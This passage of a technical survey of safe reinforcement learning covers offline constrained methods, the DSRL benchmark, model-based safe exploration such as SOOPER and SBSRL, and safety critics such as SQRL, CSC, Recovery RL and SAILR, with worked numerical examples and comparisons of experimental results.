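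The expected cost is now a weighted average over recorded data, which can be too low by chance. If 15 of 100 recorded short trips failed, the method would estimate the short route's failure rate at 0.15 and allow that route on a third of trips. The cart would actually fail on 6.7% of all trips. COptiDICE therefore applies the limit to an upper estimate of cost. To compute it, COptiDICE finds the change in the data distribution that raises the cost most while keeping the KL divergence from the original data below a chosen ε. If the upper estimate were 0.21, the cart could take the short route on only 24% of trips and would fail on 4.8% of all trips.

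Lee and colleagues tested this on 10,000 randomly generated finite problems with a cost limit of 0.1. When the policy that collected the data had an expected cost of 0.09, staying close to the data helped to meet the limit. When that policy had an expected cost of 0.11, the other methods reproduced its violations, and only COptiDICE with the upper estimate generally met the limit. On simulated robots, COptiDICE without the upper estimate often violated the cost limit.

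### CPQ: treating unfamiliar actions as costly

Constraints penalized Q-learning (CPQ), the method of Xu and colleagues, does not force the policy to match the data. It trains a separate network on the recorded actions and uses it to flag actions unlike them. The method then has three steps:

- Raise the cost critic's estimates for flagged actions above the limit.
- Train the reward critic towards r + γQ_r(s′, a′), but replace Q_r(s′, a′) with zero if Q_c(s′, a′) exceeds the limit.
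- Train the policy to maximise Q_r(s, a), again counting it as zero wherever Q_c(s, a) exceeds the limit.

The policy avoids unfamiliar actions for the same reason it avoids actions known to be harmful. Zero works as a penalty only if rewards are never negative, which Xu and colleagues assume. If every step earned −1, an unsafe action with a value of zero would be rated higher than any safe one.

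CPQ was tested on three simulated robots that had to move while limiting the torque on their joints. Half of each dataset came from a safe policy and half from an unsafe one. CPQ achieved higher reward than offline methods that use a Lagrange multiplier, and it stayed within the limit. The proof bounds the critic's estimate of cost, so the bound applies to the true cost only if the critic does not underestimate it.

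### The constrained decision transformer

*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) treats control as sequence prediction, which avoids estimating a new policy's cost. Its constrained decision transformer (CDT) learns to predict the recorded action from recent states and actions and from the reward and cost still to come in the episode. At deployment, the user sets a target reward and a target cost. After each step, the program subtracts the reward and cost just received from these targets, much as Sauté RL updates its remaining budget.

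Because CDT takes the cost target as an input, one trained policy can be used with several limits, whereas COptiDICE and CPQ need a fixed limit before training. But CDT does not guarantee that the policy will meet the target. If the cart's network learned from the half-and-half dataset and the user asked for no failures, it would imitate the trips without failures and take the short route 44% of the time. The underlying difficulty, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge, is that some trajectories in a highly random environment achieve high reward and low cost by luck.

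They also propose measuring how hard a dataset is as the best reward among trajectories within the limit minus the best reward among those at or above it. If the best safe trajectory earns 50 and the best unsafe one earns 80, the difference is −30, and a learner that pursues reward will probably break the limit. They found that ordinary offline methods could be safe without any constraint when the difference was large and positive.

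### The DSRL benchmark

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built the standard test for these methods, DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning). It has 38 tasks: 21 from Safety Gymnasium, 8 from BulletSafetyGym (which has shorter episodes) and 9 from the driving simulator MetaDrive. To collect the data, they trained online safe methods under various cost limits, then removed near-duplicate trajectories, leaving more than 75,000.

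Each offline method trains for three cost limits with three random seeds. According to *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the limits are 20, 40 and 80 for Safety Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 for the other two. The table gives average reward, then average cost, for the 23 tasks in the benchmark paper's main results. Reward is scaled from the lowest recorded return (0) to the highest (1), and cost is a multiple of the limit. The last column counts tasks where the average cost exceeded the limit.

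| Method | Safety Gymnasium | BulletSafetyGym | MetaDrive | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all data | 0.34 / 2.30 | 0.57 / 3.35 | 0.49 / 2.09 | 17 of 23 |
| Imitation of safe data | 0.27 / 0.60 | 0.48 / 0.84 | 0.20 / 1.20 | 4 of 23 |
| CDT | 0.48 / 1.01 | 0.66 / 1.08 | 0.34 / 0.59 | 10 of 23 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 0.41 / 2.88 | 0.70 / 3.70 | 0.51 / 1.01 | 16 of 23 |
| CPQ | 0.36 / 3.15 | 0.17 / 1.03 | −0.06 / 0.05 | 12 of 23 |
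| COptiDICE | 0.23 / 1.54 | 0.44 / 2.86 | 0.55 / 2.22 | 16 of 23 |

BCQ-Lagrangian adds a Lagrange multiplier to BCQ, an offline method that chooses actions close to recorded ones. CPQ did far worse here than in the paper that introduced it. On the two car tasks with buttons, its cost was about 10 and 13 times the limit, while in MetaDrive it had almost no cost but earned almost no reward. Liu and colleagues attribute such swings to errors in estimating cost.

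CDT had the best balance of reward and cost. The paper describes it as generally earning more while staying safe, but it exceeded the cost limit on 10 tasks, whereas plain imitation of safe trajectories did so on only 4. If keeping to the limit comes first, imitation was the best method in this comparison.

More data lowered costs for most methods, and CDT performed well with smaller datasets. Liu and colleagues also corrupted some datasets by relabelling a share of the high-cost trajectories as low-cost and high-reward, and CPQ's performance on Safety Gymnasium collapsed.

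DSRL tests every trained policy in a simulator. A hospital or factory that has only records cannot do this, so it has to estimate the policy's safety cost from the same data that trained it.

### Newer offline results

*Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses all 38 DSRL tasks. Much of the recent work tries to fix weaknesses in CDT. Wang and Zhou (2025) note in *Safe Decision Transformer with Learning-based Constraints* that CDT often cannot "stitch" trajectories together. If one recorded trajectory has a safe first half and another has a safe second half, a method that can stitch could combine those halves into a trajectory safer than either original.

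CDT also has trouble with several limits at once. *CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) tested it on combinations of cost limits missing from its training data, and it violated the limits severely. Replacing the transformer with Mamba, a sequence model whose running time grows only linearly with input length, reduced the violations, but the policy still failed to meet all the limits when several changed together.

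Ni and colleagues' method, CORMA, trains one small network per constraint to predict how much reward the agent can earn within that constraint's remaining budget. Another network weights and combines these predictions into a single target reward. They report better results on unseen combinations than earlier offline methods, and 37% less computing time per action than transformer-based ones.

The weighting affects safety. If one constraint allows a reward of 10 and another only 6, and the predictions are equally certain, equal weights produce a target of about 8, which is more than the stricter constraint allows. The network must therefore learn to give the stricter constraint most of the weight.

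### When an offline policy continues to learn online

A policy trained offline can improve further by acting, but its actions can then cause harm during training, and it starts to reach states that the dataset lacks. *GUARDIAN* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how this change in data can cause sudden drops in performance, and how methods that prevent these drops by staying close to the old data learn little from the new data.

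One method trains on both recorded and online data, starting mostly with recorded data and moving gradually to equal shares. Its safety during the online phase depends on a rule that someone has to supply, which classifies every action in every state as allowed or forbidden. The program then executes the allowed action closest to the agent's choice. On 26 Atari games with 100,000 steps of interaction each, the method's average normalised score, which measures reward and not safety, was 3.02, 45% above earlier methods that combine offline and online data.

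Without such a rule, the agent needs another way to predict which new actions are too risky. A learned model of the environment can provide one.

### Planning and practising in a learned model

A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and action. For safety, it also needs a margin of error for each prediction. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that generalises from nearby data points, calculates this margin directly. An ensemble of neural networks can estimate it from how much the networks disagree, which indicates a lack of data, as with CAL's cost critics.

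An agent can use a learned model to plan, by simulating several courses of action before each real step. It can also train its policy on simulated trajectories. Simulated crashes harm nobody, but a policy trained to maximise reward in the model will also exploit the model's errors. The usual precaution is to require the policy to meet the cost limit under every plausible model. For example, if the model predicts that a cart will stop 0.3 metres short of a shelf, with a margin of error of 0.5 metres, the agent must treat a collision as possible.

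As the agent collects real data, the margins shrink and more policies pass this test. In 2017, Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues turned this idea into a method with guarantees. They use a Lyapunov function, which measures distance from a safe resting state, such as a pendulum's upright position. A region is safe if this distance shrinks at every step from anywhere inside it, even when the model's error is as large as its margin allows.

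Suppose the model predicts that a controller reduces the distance by a fifth at each step. From a distance of 1, with a margin of 0.1, the next distance is at most 0.9, so the state passes. From a distance of 2, with a margin of 0.5, the next distance could be 2.1, so the state fails. The agent then takes measurements inside the region it has already certified. If the measurements reduce the margin at distance 2 to 0.3, the next distance is at most 1.9, so the region can grow.

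*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) points out two practical obstacles. The method needs someone to reset the system at every time step, and it checks states on a grid. With 100 points per dimension, a system with four state variables has 100 million grid points.

### LAMBDA, SafeDreamer and ActSafe

Later methods replaced the grid with neural networks. LAMBDA, by Yarden As and colleagues (2022), samples several plausible models and trains the policy on trajectories simulated in them. It uses the highest of the resulting estimates for both reward and cost, so it is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost. SafeDreamer, by Weidong Huang and colleagues (2024), adds cost limits to Dreamer, an algorithm that learns a compressed model of its observations and trains a policy inside it. SafeDreamer reached nearly zero cost on several Safety Gymnasium tasks,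 including some where the agent received only camera images.

Both methods can learn from images, which the 2017 method could not realistically do. However, *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) classes them among algorithms that ensure safety only at convergence and may violate limits while learning.

ActSafe, which As and colleagues introduced in 2025, is designed to keep the agent safe throughout learning. The agent first spends some episodes exploring uncertain states, using only policies that meet the safety limit under pessimistic assumptions, and then switches to maximising reward. The final policy is close to optimal if certain assumptions about the dynamics hold. Wendl and colleagues object that the agent ignores reward in the first phase and so may perform arbitrarily badly during that phase.

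### SOOPER: exploring with a safe policy in reserve

Wendl and colleagues' method, SOOPER, starts from a policy that is already safe but cautious, trained offline or in a simulator. The agent follows a new, more ambitious policy and hands control to the cautious one when the risk becomes too high. Before each action a, it checks whether

cost so far + γᵗQ̂_c(s, a) < d.

Here Q̂_c is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and following the cautious policy afterwards. Suppose the limit is 25, the cost so far is 10 and there is no discounting. The agent may take an action with an estimated cost of 12, but one with an estimated cost of 18 could bring the total to 28, so the cautious policy chooses the action instead. SOOPER needs only a policy that can continue safely in this situation, rather than the emergency stop required by MASE, described earlier.

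The new policy trains in the learned model. An imagined trajectory ends wherever the cautious policy would take over, and the agent is credited with a low estimate of the reward that policy would go on to collect. The new policy therefore learns to avoid handing over control when it can collect more reward by continuing. The agent also receives a bonus for visiting uncertain states, so it explores while pursuing reward, and SOOPER needs no separate exploration phase.

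Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. They also bound the total reward lost while learning, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero when the dynamics are smooth enough. The proofs assume Gaussian noise, known limits on how sharply the dynamics can vary, and error margins that contain the true dynamics. The most demanding assumption is that the cautious policy, which serves as the fallback, meets the limit under every model that is plausible at the start.

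The experiments used an ensemble of neural networks, and nobody has proved that its margins contain the real dynamics. On five simulated tasks where the real dynamics differed from those used to train the cautious policy, SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout learning. Its final reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that stayed within the limit.

Wendl and colleagues also tested the move from offline to online learning. They trained a cautious policy on 2 million recorded steps of the point robot's goal task, then continued training it with each method. SOOPER improved the policy substantially while satisfying the constraint and outperformed all the other methods. They also tested SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car that had to drive around tyres, starting from a cautious policy from a simulator. SOOPER roughly doubled that policy's reward and stayed within the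 limit throughout five runs.

### SBSRL: checking a sample of possible worlds

SOOPER makes its cost estimate pessimistic by adding a penalty for uncertainty to every imagined step. Vignola and colleagues argue that such penalties can make an agent too cautious. Their method, SBSRL, instead draws a finite number of plausible dynamics models and requires the policy to meet a slightly tightened limit in each. As real data arrive, it adjusts the sampled models to stay within the model's current margins of error.

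SBSRL also replaces the exploration bonus with a constraint that each new policy must visit states whose total uncertainty is above a threshold. If the policy with the highest predicted reward already does so, the constraint has no effect. The algorithm stops when no safe policy can reach the threshold, because there is then little left to learn.

The safety proof depends on at least one sample being close to the truth. With n state variables, the number of samples M must satisfy

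M ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−n(½B² + φ))),

where δ sets the allowed probability of missing the truth, B bounds how far the real dynamics can be from the initial model, and φ grows as the required closeness increases. With δ = 0.05, B = 2, φ = 1 and four state variables, this gives about 490,000 samples. With the 45 observed variables in the race-car experiment, the same settings would require more than 10⁵⁸. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice.

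SBSRL also provably stops after a finite number of episodes with a policy that is nearly optimal among those it can reach by gradual, safe changes. The agent will not find a better policy if every path to it passes through unsafe ones. Like SOOPER, SBSRL needs prior knowledge that guarantees at least one safe policy at the start, and it needs a reset after each episode.

With Gaussian processes, SBSRL stayed within the limit on two swing-up tasks, one with a pendulum and one with a pole on a cart. A version that applied the limit only to the average model exceeded it on both. On the pendulum, SBSRL also learned faster than ActSafe with three or five episodes of pure exploration.

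The race-car experiment used a neural ensemble and started from recorded real-world trajectories. In three runs, SBSRL improved on the offline policy and stayed safe while learning online, whereas a version that used the ensemble's average cost estimate had higher costs. The evidence for both SOOPER and SBSRL includes tests on a physical machine, but these were limited to one kind of task and a few runs, and they used neural networks that the proofs do not cover.

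### Is model-based learning on-policy or off-policy?

These methods are hard to classify as on-policy or off-policy because they train the dynamics model and the policy on different data. The dynamics model learns what follows each action in each state, so it can use transitions from any policy, as a cost critic can. The policy learns from imagined trajectories, which the program can generate again after every update.

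A designer could therefore run PPO inside a model fitted to a replay buffer, which would train the policy on-policy and the model off-policy. If a fixed dataset replaced the buffer, the procedure would be offline with respect to the real environment, but PPO would still train on a fresh imagined batch for each update. SOOPER's implementation follows MBPO, an earlier model-based algorithm that trains SAC on imagined transitions, so SOOPER trains both its policy and its model off-policy.

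Training in a learned model also changes the usual trade-offs. On-policy methods need many steps, which take only computing time in a model, but their fresh batches give unbiased estimates only of the policy's cost in that model. Suppose the short route fails on 20% of trips, but the model predicts 10%. PPO-Lagrangian could then settle on the short route for half of all trips, with an overall failure rate of exactly 5% in the model and 10% in reality. More simulated trips would not reveal the error, but recorded trips on the short route, from any policy, could correct it.

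## How do safety critics stop failures during training?

A safety critic estimates how likely each action is to end in failure, and the agent uses the estimate to reject dangerous actions before taking them. By contrast, a cost limit applies to a policy's average behaviour, so an agent can meet it and still crash occasionally.

### What a safety critic estimates

Let I(s) be 1 if state s is a failure, such as a fallen robot, and 0 otherwise, and suppose each episode ends at the first failure. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, define the safety critic by the equation

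Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) γ_safe E[Q_safe(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the policy's next action. In a failed state the value is 1. In any other state it is the expected value one step later, multiplied by a discount factor γ_safe. Applying the equation repeatedly gives the sum, over all k, of γ_safeᵏ times the probability that the failure comes exactly k steps from now. With γ_safe = 1, this is the probability of ever failing.

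A safety critic learns from stored transitions in the same way as a cost critic. If the only cost is 1 for a failure that ends the episode, the two estimate the same quantity. But SAC-Lagrangian uses its cost critic only to update the policy, so the agent takes whatever action the policy produces. With a safety critic, the agent checks each action before taking it, which can prevent failures that the policy has not yet learned to avoid.

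The check compares the estimate with a threshold ε. It turns the policy π into a masked policy:

π̄(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) if Q_safe(s, a) ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a cart's policy turns left, goes straight or turns right with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the critic's estimates for these actions are 0.3, 0.05 and 0.02. With ε = 0.1, the mask removes the left turn, and the cart goes straight with probability 0.6 and turns right with probability 0.4.

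### How far ahead the estimate reaches

The discount usually makes the estimate lower than the true probability of failure. Srinivasan and colleagues use a threshold of ε = 0.1 and a discount of γ_safe = 0.7 by default. If an action makes a failure certain in six steps, its value is 0.7⁶ = 0.118, and the agent rejects it. If the failure is seven steps away, the value is 0.082, and the agent accepts the action even though failure is still certain. An action with a 14% chance of immediate failure also passes, because 0.7 × 0.14 = 0.098.

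With a discount of 0.99, the same threshold would catch an inevitable failure up to 229 steps ahead. But in *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) plotted their critic's estimates on navigation tasks and found that too high a discount spread high estimated risk over so much of the map that safe and unsafe states were hard to tell apart. The right setting depends on how quickly the machine can get out of danger, so six steps may be plenty for a small robot that can stop at once but far too few for a loaded truck.

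### SQRL: failing in one task to learn another safely

Srinivasan and colleagues' method, safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning (SQRL), first trains the critic where failures are tolerable, such as in a simulator or on a robot moving slowly with a person nearby. It then uses the critic to protect the agent as the agent learns a more dangerous task. The designer has to supply only the failure signal I(s), which is usually easy to define, such as whether the robot has fallen or the hand has dropped the object.

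Pre-training repeats four steps:

- Train the policy with SAC on a replay buffer of past experience.
- Run a few episodes with the masked policy, and store them in a second, smaller buffer.
- In those episodes, prefer actions whose estimated risk is just below the threshold.
- Update the safety critic from the smaller buffer.

Preferring borderline actions gives the critic data where its mistakes matter most. If an action with an estimate of 0.09 often leads to failure, the agent has been accepting actions it should reject.

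In the second phase, called fine-tuning, the agent starts from the pre-trained policy and learns the new task. At each step it samples several actions, discards those for which the critic's estimate is above the threshold, and picks among the rest according to the policy's probabilities. If every sample is above the threshold, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. The policy update also includes a Lagrange multiplier on the critic's estimate, so that the policy learns to propose acceptable actions and depends less on this filtering.

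SQRL trains its policy off-policy, on everything in the replay buffer, but trains its critic only on recent episodes. Srinivasan and colleagues argue that old data would make the critic too pessimistic. Early policies act almost at random, so even a careful action may be followed by a reckless one that causes a crash, and the critic would then overestimate the risk of the careful action.

That argument holds fully only if the critic's target uses the recorded next action. SQRL's implementation instead draws a new next action from the current policy, as other off-policy critics do to avoid the problem. The small buffer more likely helps by concentrating the network's training on states that the current policy visits. With the small buffer, the four-legged robot fell less often in pre-training and earned more reward in fine-tuning.

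Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated tasks:

- **2D navigation.** A narrow bridge between two lava pits leads to the goal, and a longer path goes around them. Random noise disturbs every move. SQRL failed in about 1% of episodes during fine-tuning.
- **Four-legged robot.** The robot learned to run at 0.3 metres per second and then at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time with SQRL, and about three times as often with ordinary SAC.
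- **Robot hand.** A five-fingered hand learned to turn a cube by a quarter turn and then further. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but SAC ended up better at turning it.

These rates leave out failures in pre-training, which lasted between 50,000 and a million steps. The comparison between methods is fair because all of them had the same two phases, but the rates greatly understate the total number of failures.

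In the navigation task, the threshold ε controlled how much risk the agent took. With ε = 0.05, the agent took the long way round, and with ε = 0.2 it crossed the bridge.

### SQRL's four assumptions

Srinivasan and colleagues prove, under four assumptions, that every policy during fine-tuning has a discounted probability of failure below ε. They do not enforce these assumptions in their experiments.

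The first assumption, that the critic is exact after pre-training, never holds for a neural network. The implementation also departs from the theory, in which the critic estimates the risk of the masked policy. The critic's target instead uses next actions from the unmasked policy, because the early critic rejected too many safe actions. This change should by itself raise the risk estimates, since the unmasked policy also takes the actions that the mask would remove.

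The second assumption is that any action that can lead directly to failure does so with a probability above ε. The proof depends on this assumption, which rules out small risks. Suppose driving close to a shelf carries a 5% risk of a crash at each step, and the pre-trained policy always returns to the middle of the aisle afterwards. The critic then gives one step near the shelf a low estimated risk, because the estimate assumes a return to the middle. If the new task rewards driving near the shelf, the new policy can stay there at every step. Each step passes the check, but the probability of a crash over 20 steps is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Updating the critic would eventually correct the estimate, but the pseudocode for fine-tuning leaves the critic unchanged.

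The assumption excludes this case, but it also excludes most physical tasks. On the noisy bridge, the risk of falling presumably rises gradually as the agent nears the edge. Even where small risks are absent, the discount lets some larger ones through. With γ_safe = 0.7, an immediate risk of 12% has a value of 0.084, which is below the threshold ε = 0.1, so the mask allows the action. The mask blocks an immediate risk only if its probability exceeds ε/γ_safe, or 14.3%.

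The third assumption is that the pre-training data cover every state and action that occurs in fine-tuning. This will rarely hold exactly, because a new task usually takes the agent into new states. One test also raised the friction under the robot's feet by 25%, which changes what actions do even in familiar states. Srinivasan and colleagues list unfamiliar inputs to the critic as a subject for future work.

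The fourth assumption is that every safe state has a safe action. As written, it requires only that some action has a non-zero chance of leading to another state that is not yet a failure. A robot that is already toppling meets this condition for several steps, even though it can no longer avoid falling. The proof requires a stronger condition, that every state the agent can reach has an action below the threshold.

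SQRL's guarantee therefore says little about real tasks, and the case for the method rests on its experiments.

### What the agent does after a rejection

When the critic rejects an action, something else has to choose a replacement. Methods differ most in how they make that choice and in where the critic's examples of failure come from.

| Method | Base algorithm | Source of failure examples | After a rejection |
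|---|---|---|---|
| SQRL | SAC | Pre-training where failure is tolerable | Agent samples other actions |
| CSC | Trust-region updates, as in TRPO | The agent's own failures | Agent samples up to 100 actions |
| Recovery RL | SAC | Recorded violations, then the agent's own | Recovery policy acts |
| SAILR | PPO | Data or a model for a backup policy | Backup policy acts, and the learner's episode ends |
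| DESTA | SAC | Costs met during training | Learned safety policy acts |
| Reachability critics | Q-learning, SAC and others | A measure of distance from failure | Usually the safest known action |

Conservative safety critics (CSC), by Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, resample like SQRL but need no pre-training phase. To make up for this, the critic deliberately overestimates risk. Its training loss adds the term

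α(E_data[Q] − E_π[Q])

to the usual squared error. Minimising this term lowers the estimates for recorded actions and raises them for actions that the current policy would choose. An action that the policy favours but has rarely tried therefore looks more dangerous than the data alone would suggest.

The threshold is ε = (1 − γ)(χ − V), where χ is the allowed probability of failure per episode and V is the agent's failure rate in the previous round. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and V = 0.01, the threshold is 0.0002. If V is above χ, the threshold is negative and no action can pass. The agent then samples 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated probability of failure. According to the implementation notes, it does the same when some samples pass, which would mean the threshold doesn't affect the choice.

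Choosing the action with the lowest of 100 risk estimates favours actions whose risk the critic underestimates. The same selection effect misleads cost critics. Deliberately overestimating risk works against this effect.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested CSC on five simulated tasks: a point robot and a car avoiding traps, two tasks in which an arm pushes a block, and a walking four-legged robot. CSC cut failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, including CPO, and earned similar or better reward. They also proved a bound on the failure probability after each update. The bound subtracts a term for the critic's overestimation but keeps the term that makes CPO's bound loose. If the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, the bound on total failures grows with the square root of the number of steps, so four times as much training at most doubles that bound.

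Resampling works only if the policy has a reasonable chance of proposing a safe action. When a robot arm is moving fast towards an obstacle, all 100 samples may be similar actions that lead to a collision. Recovery RL, the method of Thananjeyan and colleagues, instead hands control to a second policy trained only to lower the critic's estimate of risk. The task policy can then optimize reward alone.

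Overriding the task policy can interfere with its learning. Suppose the task policy proposes a right turn and the recovery policy turns left instead. If the replay buffer records only "left", the task policy never learns what happens when it proposes "right" and may keep proposing it. Recovery RL therefore stores the transition twice. The critic and the recovery policy learn from the left turn that the agent took, and the task policy learns from the right turn it proposed, paired with the safe outcome of turning left. Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the agent without this relabelling on one task, and it rarely completed the task.

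The Recovery RL paper compares its method with five other safe methods, including SQRL, on six simulated tasks. All were built on SAC, and those with a safety critic started from the same pre-trained one. Each method was scored by dividing its successes by its violations during online training. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a physical surgical robot that steered around obstacles using camera images, its ratio was about three times as high as for an unconstrained agent and a Lagrangian one. Each method was run three times on the robot.

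In the two tasks where an arm had to pull a block from among others, a recovery policy that planned with a learned model did well, but one without a model did much worse. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations happened, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy couldn't avoid it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest using such warnings to call a human supervisor instead.

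### Comparing an action with a backup policy

A fixed risk threshold can make failure more likely when the agent is already in danger. Suppose the agent proposes an action with a 0.3 probability of failure, but the backup policy would fail with probability 0.6 from the same state. A threshold of 0.1 rejects the action and switches to the backup policy, which doubles the risk.

SAILR, by Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, avoids this by comparing the two. It rejects an action only if

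Q(s, a) − Q(s, μ) > η,

where μ is the backup policy, Q(s, a) is the estimated risk of taking the action and then following μ, and Q(s, μ) is the risk of following μ straight away. In the example the difference is −0.3, so the action goes ahead. In a state where the backup policy is perfectly safe, the same action has a difference of 0.3 and SAILR rejects it. The backup policy needs to be safe only from the starting state, and it need not earn any reward.

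The rule also limits how much small risks can add up. With exact estimates and η = 0, no accepted action increases the risk, so the agent is at least as safe as the backup policy. With a positive η, the bound on the failure probability rises by η/(1 − γ). If γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.001 per step adds up to 0.1 over the episode.

When SAILR rejects an action, the backup policy takes over, and the learner receives a reward of −1. The learner's training record ends at the rejection and leaves out what the backup policy does next. The record therefore contains only data from the learner, which suits PPO because it needs data from its own policy. The learner also comes to avoid rejections, so it can eventually act without the backup policy.

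That last step works only if the rule leaves at least one acceptable action in every state. Otherwise the learner may earn more by collecting reward on the way to a state where rejection is certain, even with the −1. Wagener and colleagues saw something similar with a simulated running robot that had to keep part of its body within a range of heights. A simple rule based on the predicted height prevented every violation in training, but the policy was consistently unsafe once they removed the rule. They think the rule probably left some states with no acceptable action. Versions that planned several steps ahead produced policies that were safe on their own.

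On this task and one with a point robot, SAILR had far fewer violations in training than CPO, Lagrangian PPO, or Lagrangian PPO with CSC's critic. But CSC was designed to learn from only a failure signal, and SAILR was given more. On the point robot, for example, SAILR had a braking policy, a cost that rose as the robot neared the boundary and, in some versions, a model of the robot.

The 2026 method SOOPER, described earlier, resembles SAILR in design. Both estimate an action's risk as if the backup policy took over immediately afterwards, so the risk being estimated does not change as the learner changes. Unlike SAILR, SOOPER does not penalise the learner when the backup policy takes over.

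### Interventions without a probability threshold

*DESTA* (Mguni, Islam and colleagues, 2023) learns when to intervene. It trains three policies with SAC. One pursues the task, one chooses safe actions, and the third decides at each step which of the two will act. Every intervention incurs a fixed penalty c. If the expected future cost is 3 when the task policy acts and 1 when the safe policy intervenes, intervening is worthwhile when c is below 2. Because the designer sets this penalty instead of a limit on risk, it is harder to say in advance how safe the agent will be.

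Mguni and colleagues tested DESTA on Lunar Lander, on the grid world Frozen Lake and on a route-finding task where the shortest path crosses a dangerous zone. DESTA had lower costs than CPO and the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO, and it was the fastest to learn the best safe route on the route-finding task. It can also protect an existing policy, and was tested with an ordinary shortest-path algorithm and with a SAC agent trained without regard to safety. None of the competing methods used a safety critic, so the results don't show whether learning when to intervene works better than using a threshold.

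Reachability critics replace the probability of failure with a margin. Let ℓ(s) be the distance to the nearest unsafe state, with negative values inside the unsafe region. Jaime Fisac and colleagues proposed the following equation in 2019:

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s) + γ min(ℓ(s), max Q(s′, a′)), with the maximum over all actions a′.

As γ approaches 1, Q approaches the smallest margin the agent will reach if it takes action a and then acts as safely as it can. If a cart that brakes at once would get no closer than 0.2 metres to a shelf, Q is 0.2 and the action is acceptable. If even full braking would leave the cart 0.1 metres inside the shelf, Q is −0.1.

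SQRL's critic estimates whether the current policy will fail, whereas a reachability critic estimates whether failure is still avoidable. The reachability criterion permits more behavior, but it is safe only if the agent acts to avoid failure before it becomes inevitable. Fisac and colleagues used the reachability equation with several standard algorithms on simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions, and checked the results against exact solutions where available. In 2022, Dongjie Yu and colleagues used a reachability value as the constraint in the policy update.

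### How critics compare under the same conditions

In *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* (2023), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt several methods on TD3 and tested them on six simulated tasks. The table shows the percentage of all training steps that were unsafe.

| Task | TD3 alone | Lagrangian | Recovery RL | USL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with a speed limit | 62.6 | 8.0 | 8.3 | 0.6 |
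| Cart-pole | 20.0 | 9.1 | 16.6 | 1.8 |
| Quadrotor | 42.2 | 12.2 | 25.1 | 5.4 |
| Point robot, goal | 12.8 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| Arm pushing a cube | 12.4 | 10.4 | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| Driving | 6.2 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 1.3 |

Recovery RL had more unsafe steps than the plain Lagrangian method on every task except pushing the cube. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors in the critic. They also warn that the two policies can work against each other and leave the agent stuck at the edge of the safe region.

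The test may have been unfavourable to Recovery RL. Recovery RL reports that pre-training on recorded violations is critical, and Zhang and colleagues do not mention doing any. Recovery RL also assumes that a violation ends the episode, whereas an ant in this test can exceed its speed limit for hundreds of steps. Even so, the results suggest that a safety critic without pre-training may protect an agent less well than a multiplier does.

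Zhang and colleagues' USL (Unrolling Safety Layer) repairs a rejected action instead of replacing it. It first trains the policy with a fixed penalty on estimated cost above the threshold. If an action's estimated cost is still above the threshold, USL adjusts the action in up to 20 small steps, each in the direction that lowers the critic's estimate fastest. On the ant task, 39% of the trained agent's steps were unsafe with the repair alone, 5% with the penalty alone and 0.6% with both.

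USL's repair step makes each decision about five times slower, although the program can still make 400 a second. USL can also be too cautious. On the point robot's goal task, its return was 6.4, about half of Recovery RL's.

### Where the failures come from

A safety critic can prevent failures only after it has learned what leads to them. In the experiments by Bharadhwaj and colleagues, CSC had quite a few failures early in training even with the limit set to zero.

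Conservative estimates don't remove this problem. Before the first failure, every training target is either zero or based on the network's own predictions. The extra term in CSC's loss can raise the estimates for unfamiliar actions, but it doesn't indicate which of them are dangerous. It mainly keeps the agent closer to what it has tried. After some failures, the overestimation helps the agent keep well away from similar situations.

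Another approach is to collect failures in advance. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues placed the agent in various parts of the map and steered it towards the nearest obstacle. For the block task, they guided the arm to the target block and added random noise to its movements once it was close, making it likely to knock something over. The data need not show how to do the task, and on the block task 1,000 transitions were enough for good performance. This approach works when someone can arrange a gentle collision under supervision. Nobody can do that with patients or motorway traffic, and existing records may contain few failures or none.

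SQRL moves the failures to a simulator or an easier task, which avoids the harm but relies on the critic staying accurate when it is transferred to the target task. SAILR and reachability critics need fewer failures because they start with other knowledge, such as a backup policy, a model or a measure of distance. With a distance measure, a critic can learn about collisions from a cart that passes 5 centimetres from a shelf without hitting it. But someone has to supply the measure, which is difficult for failures such as dropping a cube. A critic can also learn from when a person intervenes.

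An agent can also learn more from the failures that do occur. MICE, the 2025 method described earlier, stores costly states in memory, so one accident immediately affects its cost estimates for similar states. MICE does not reject actions, but a safety critic could use the same memory.

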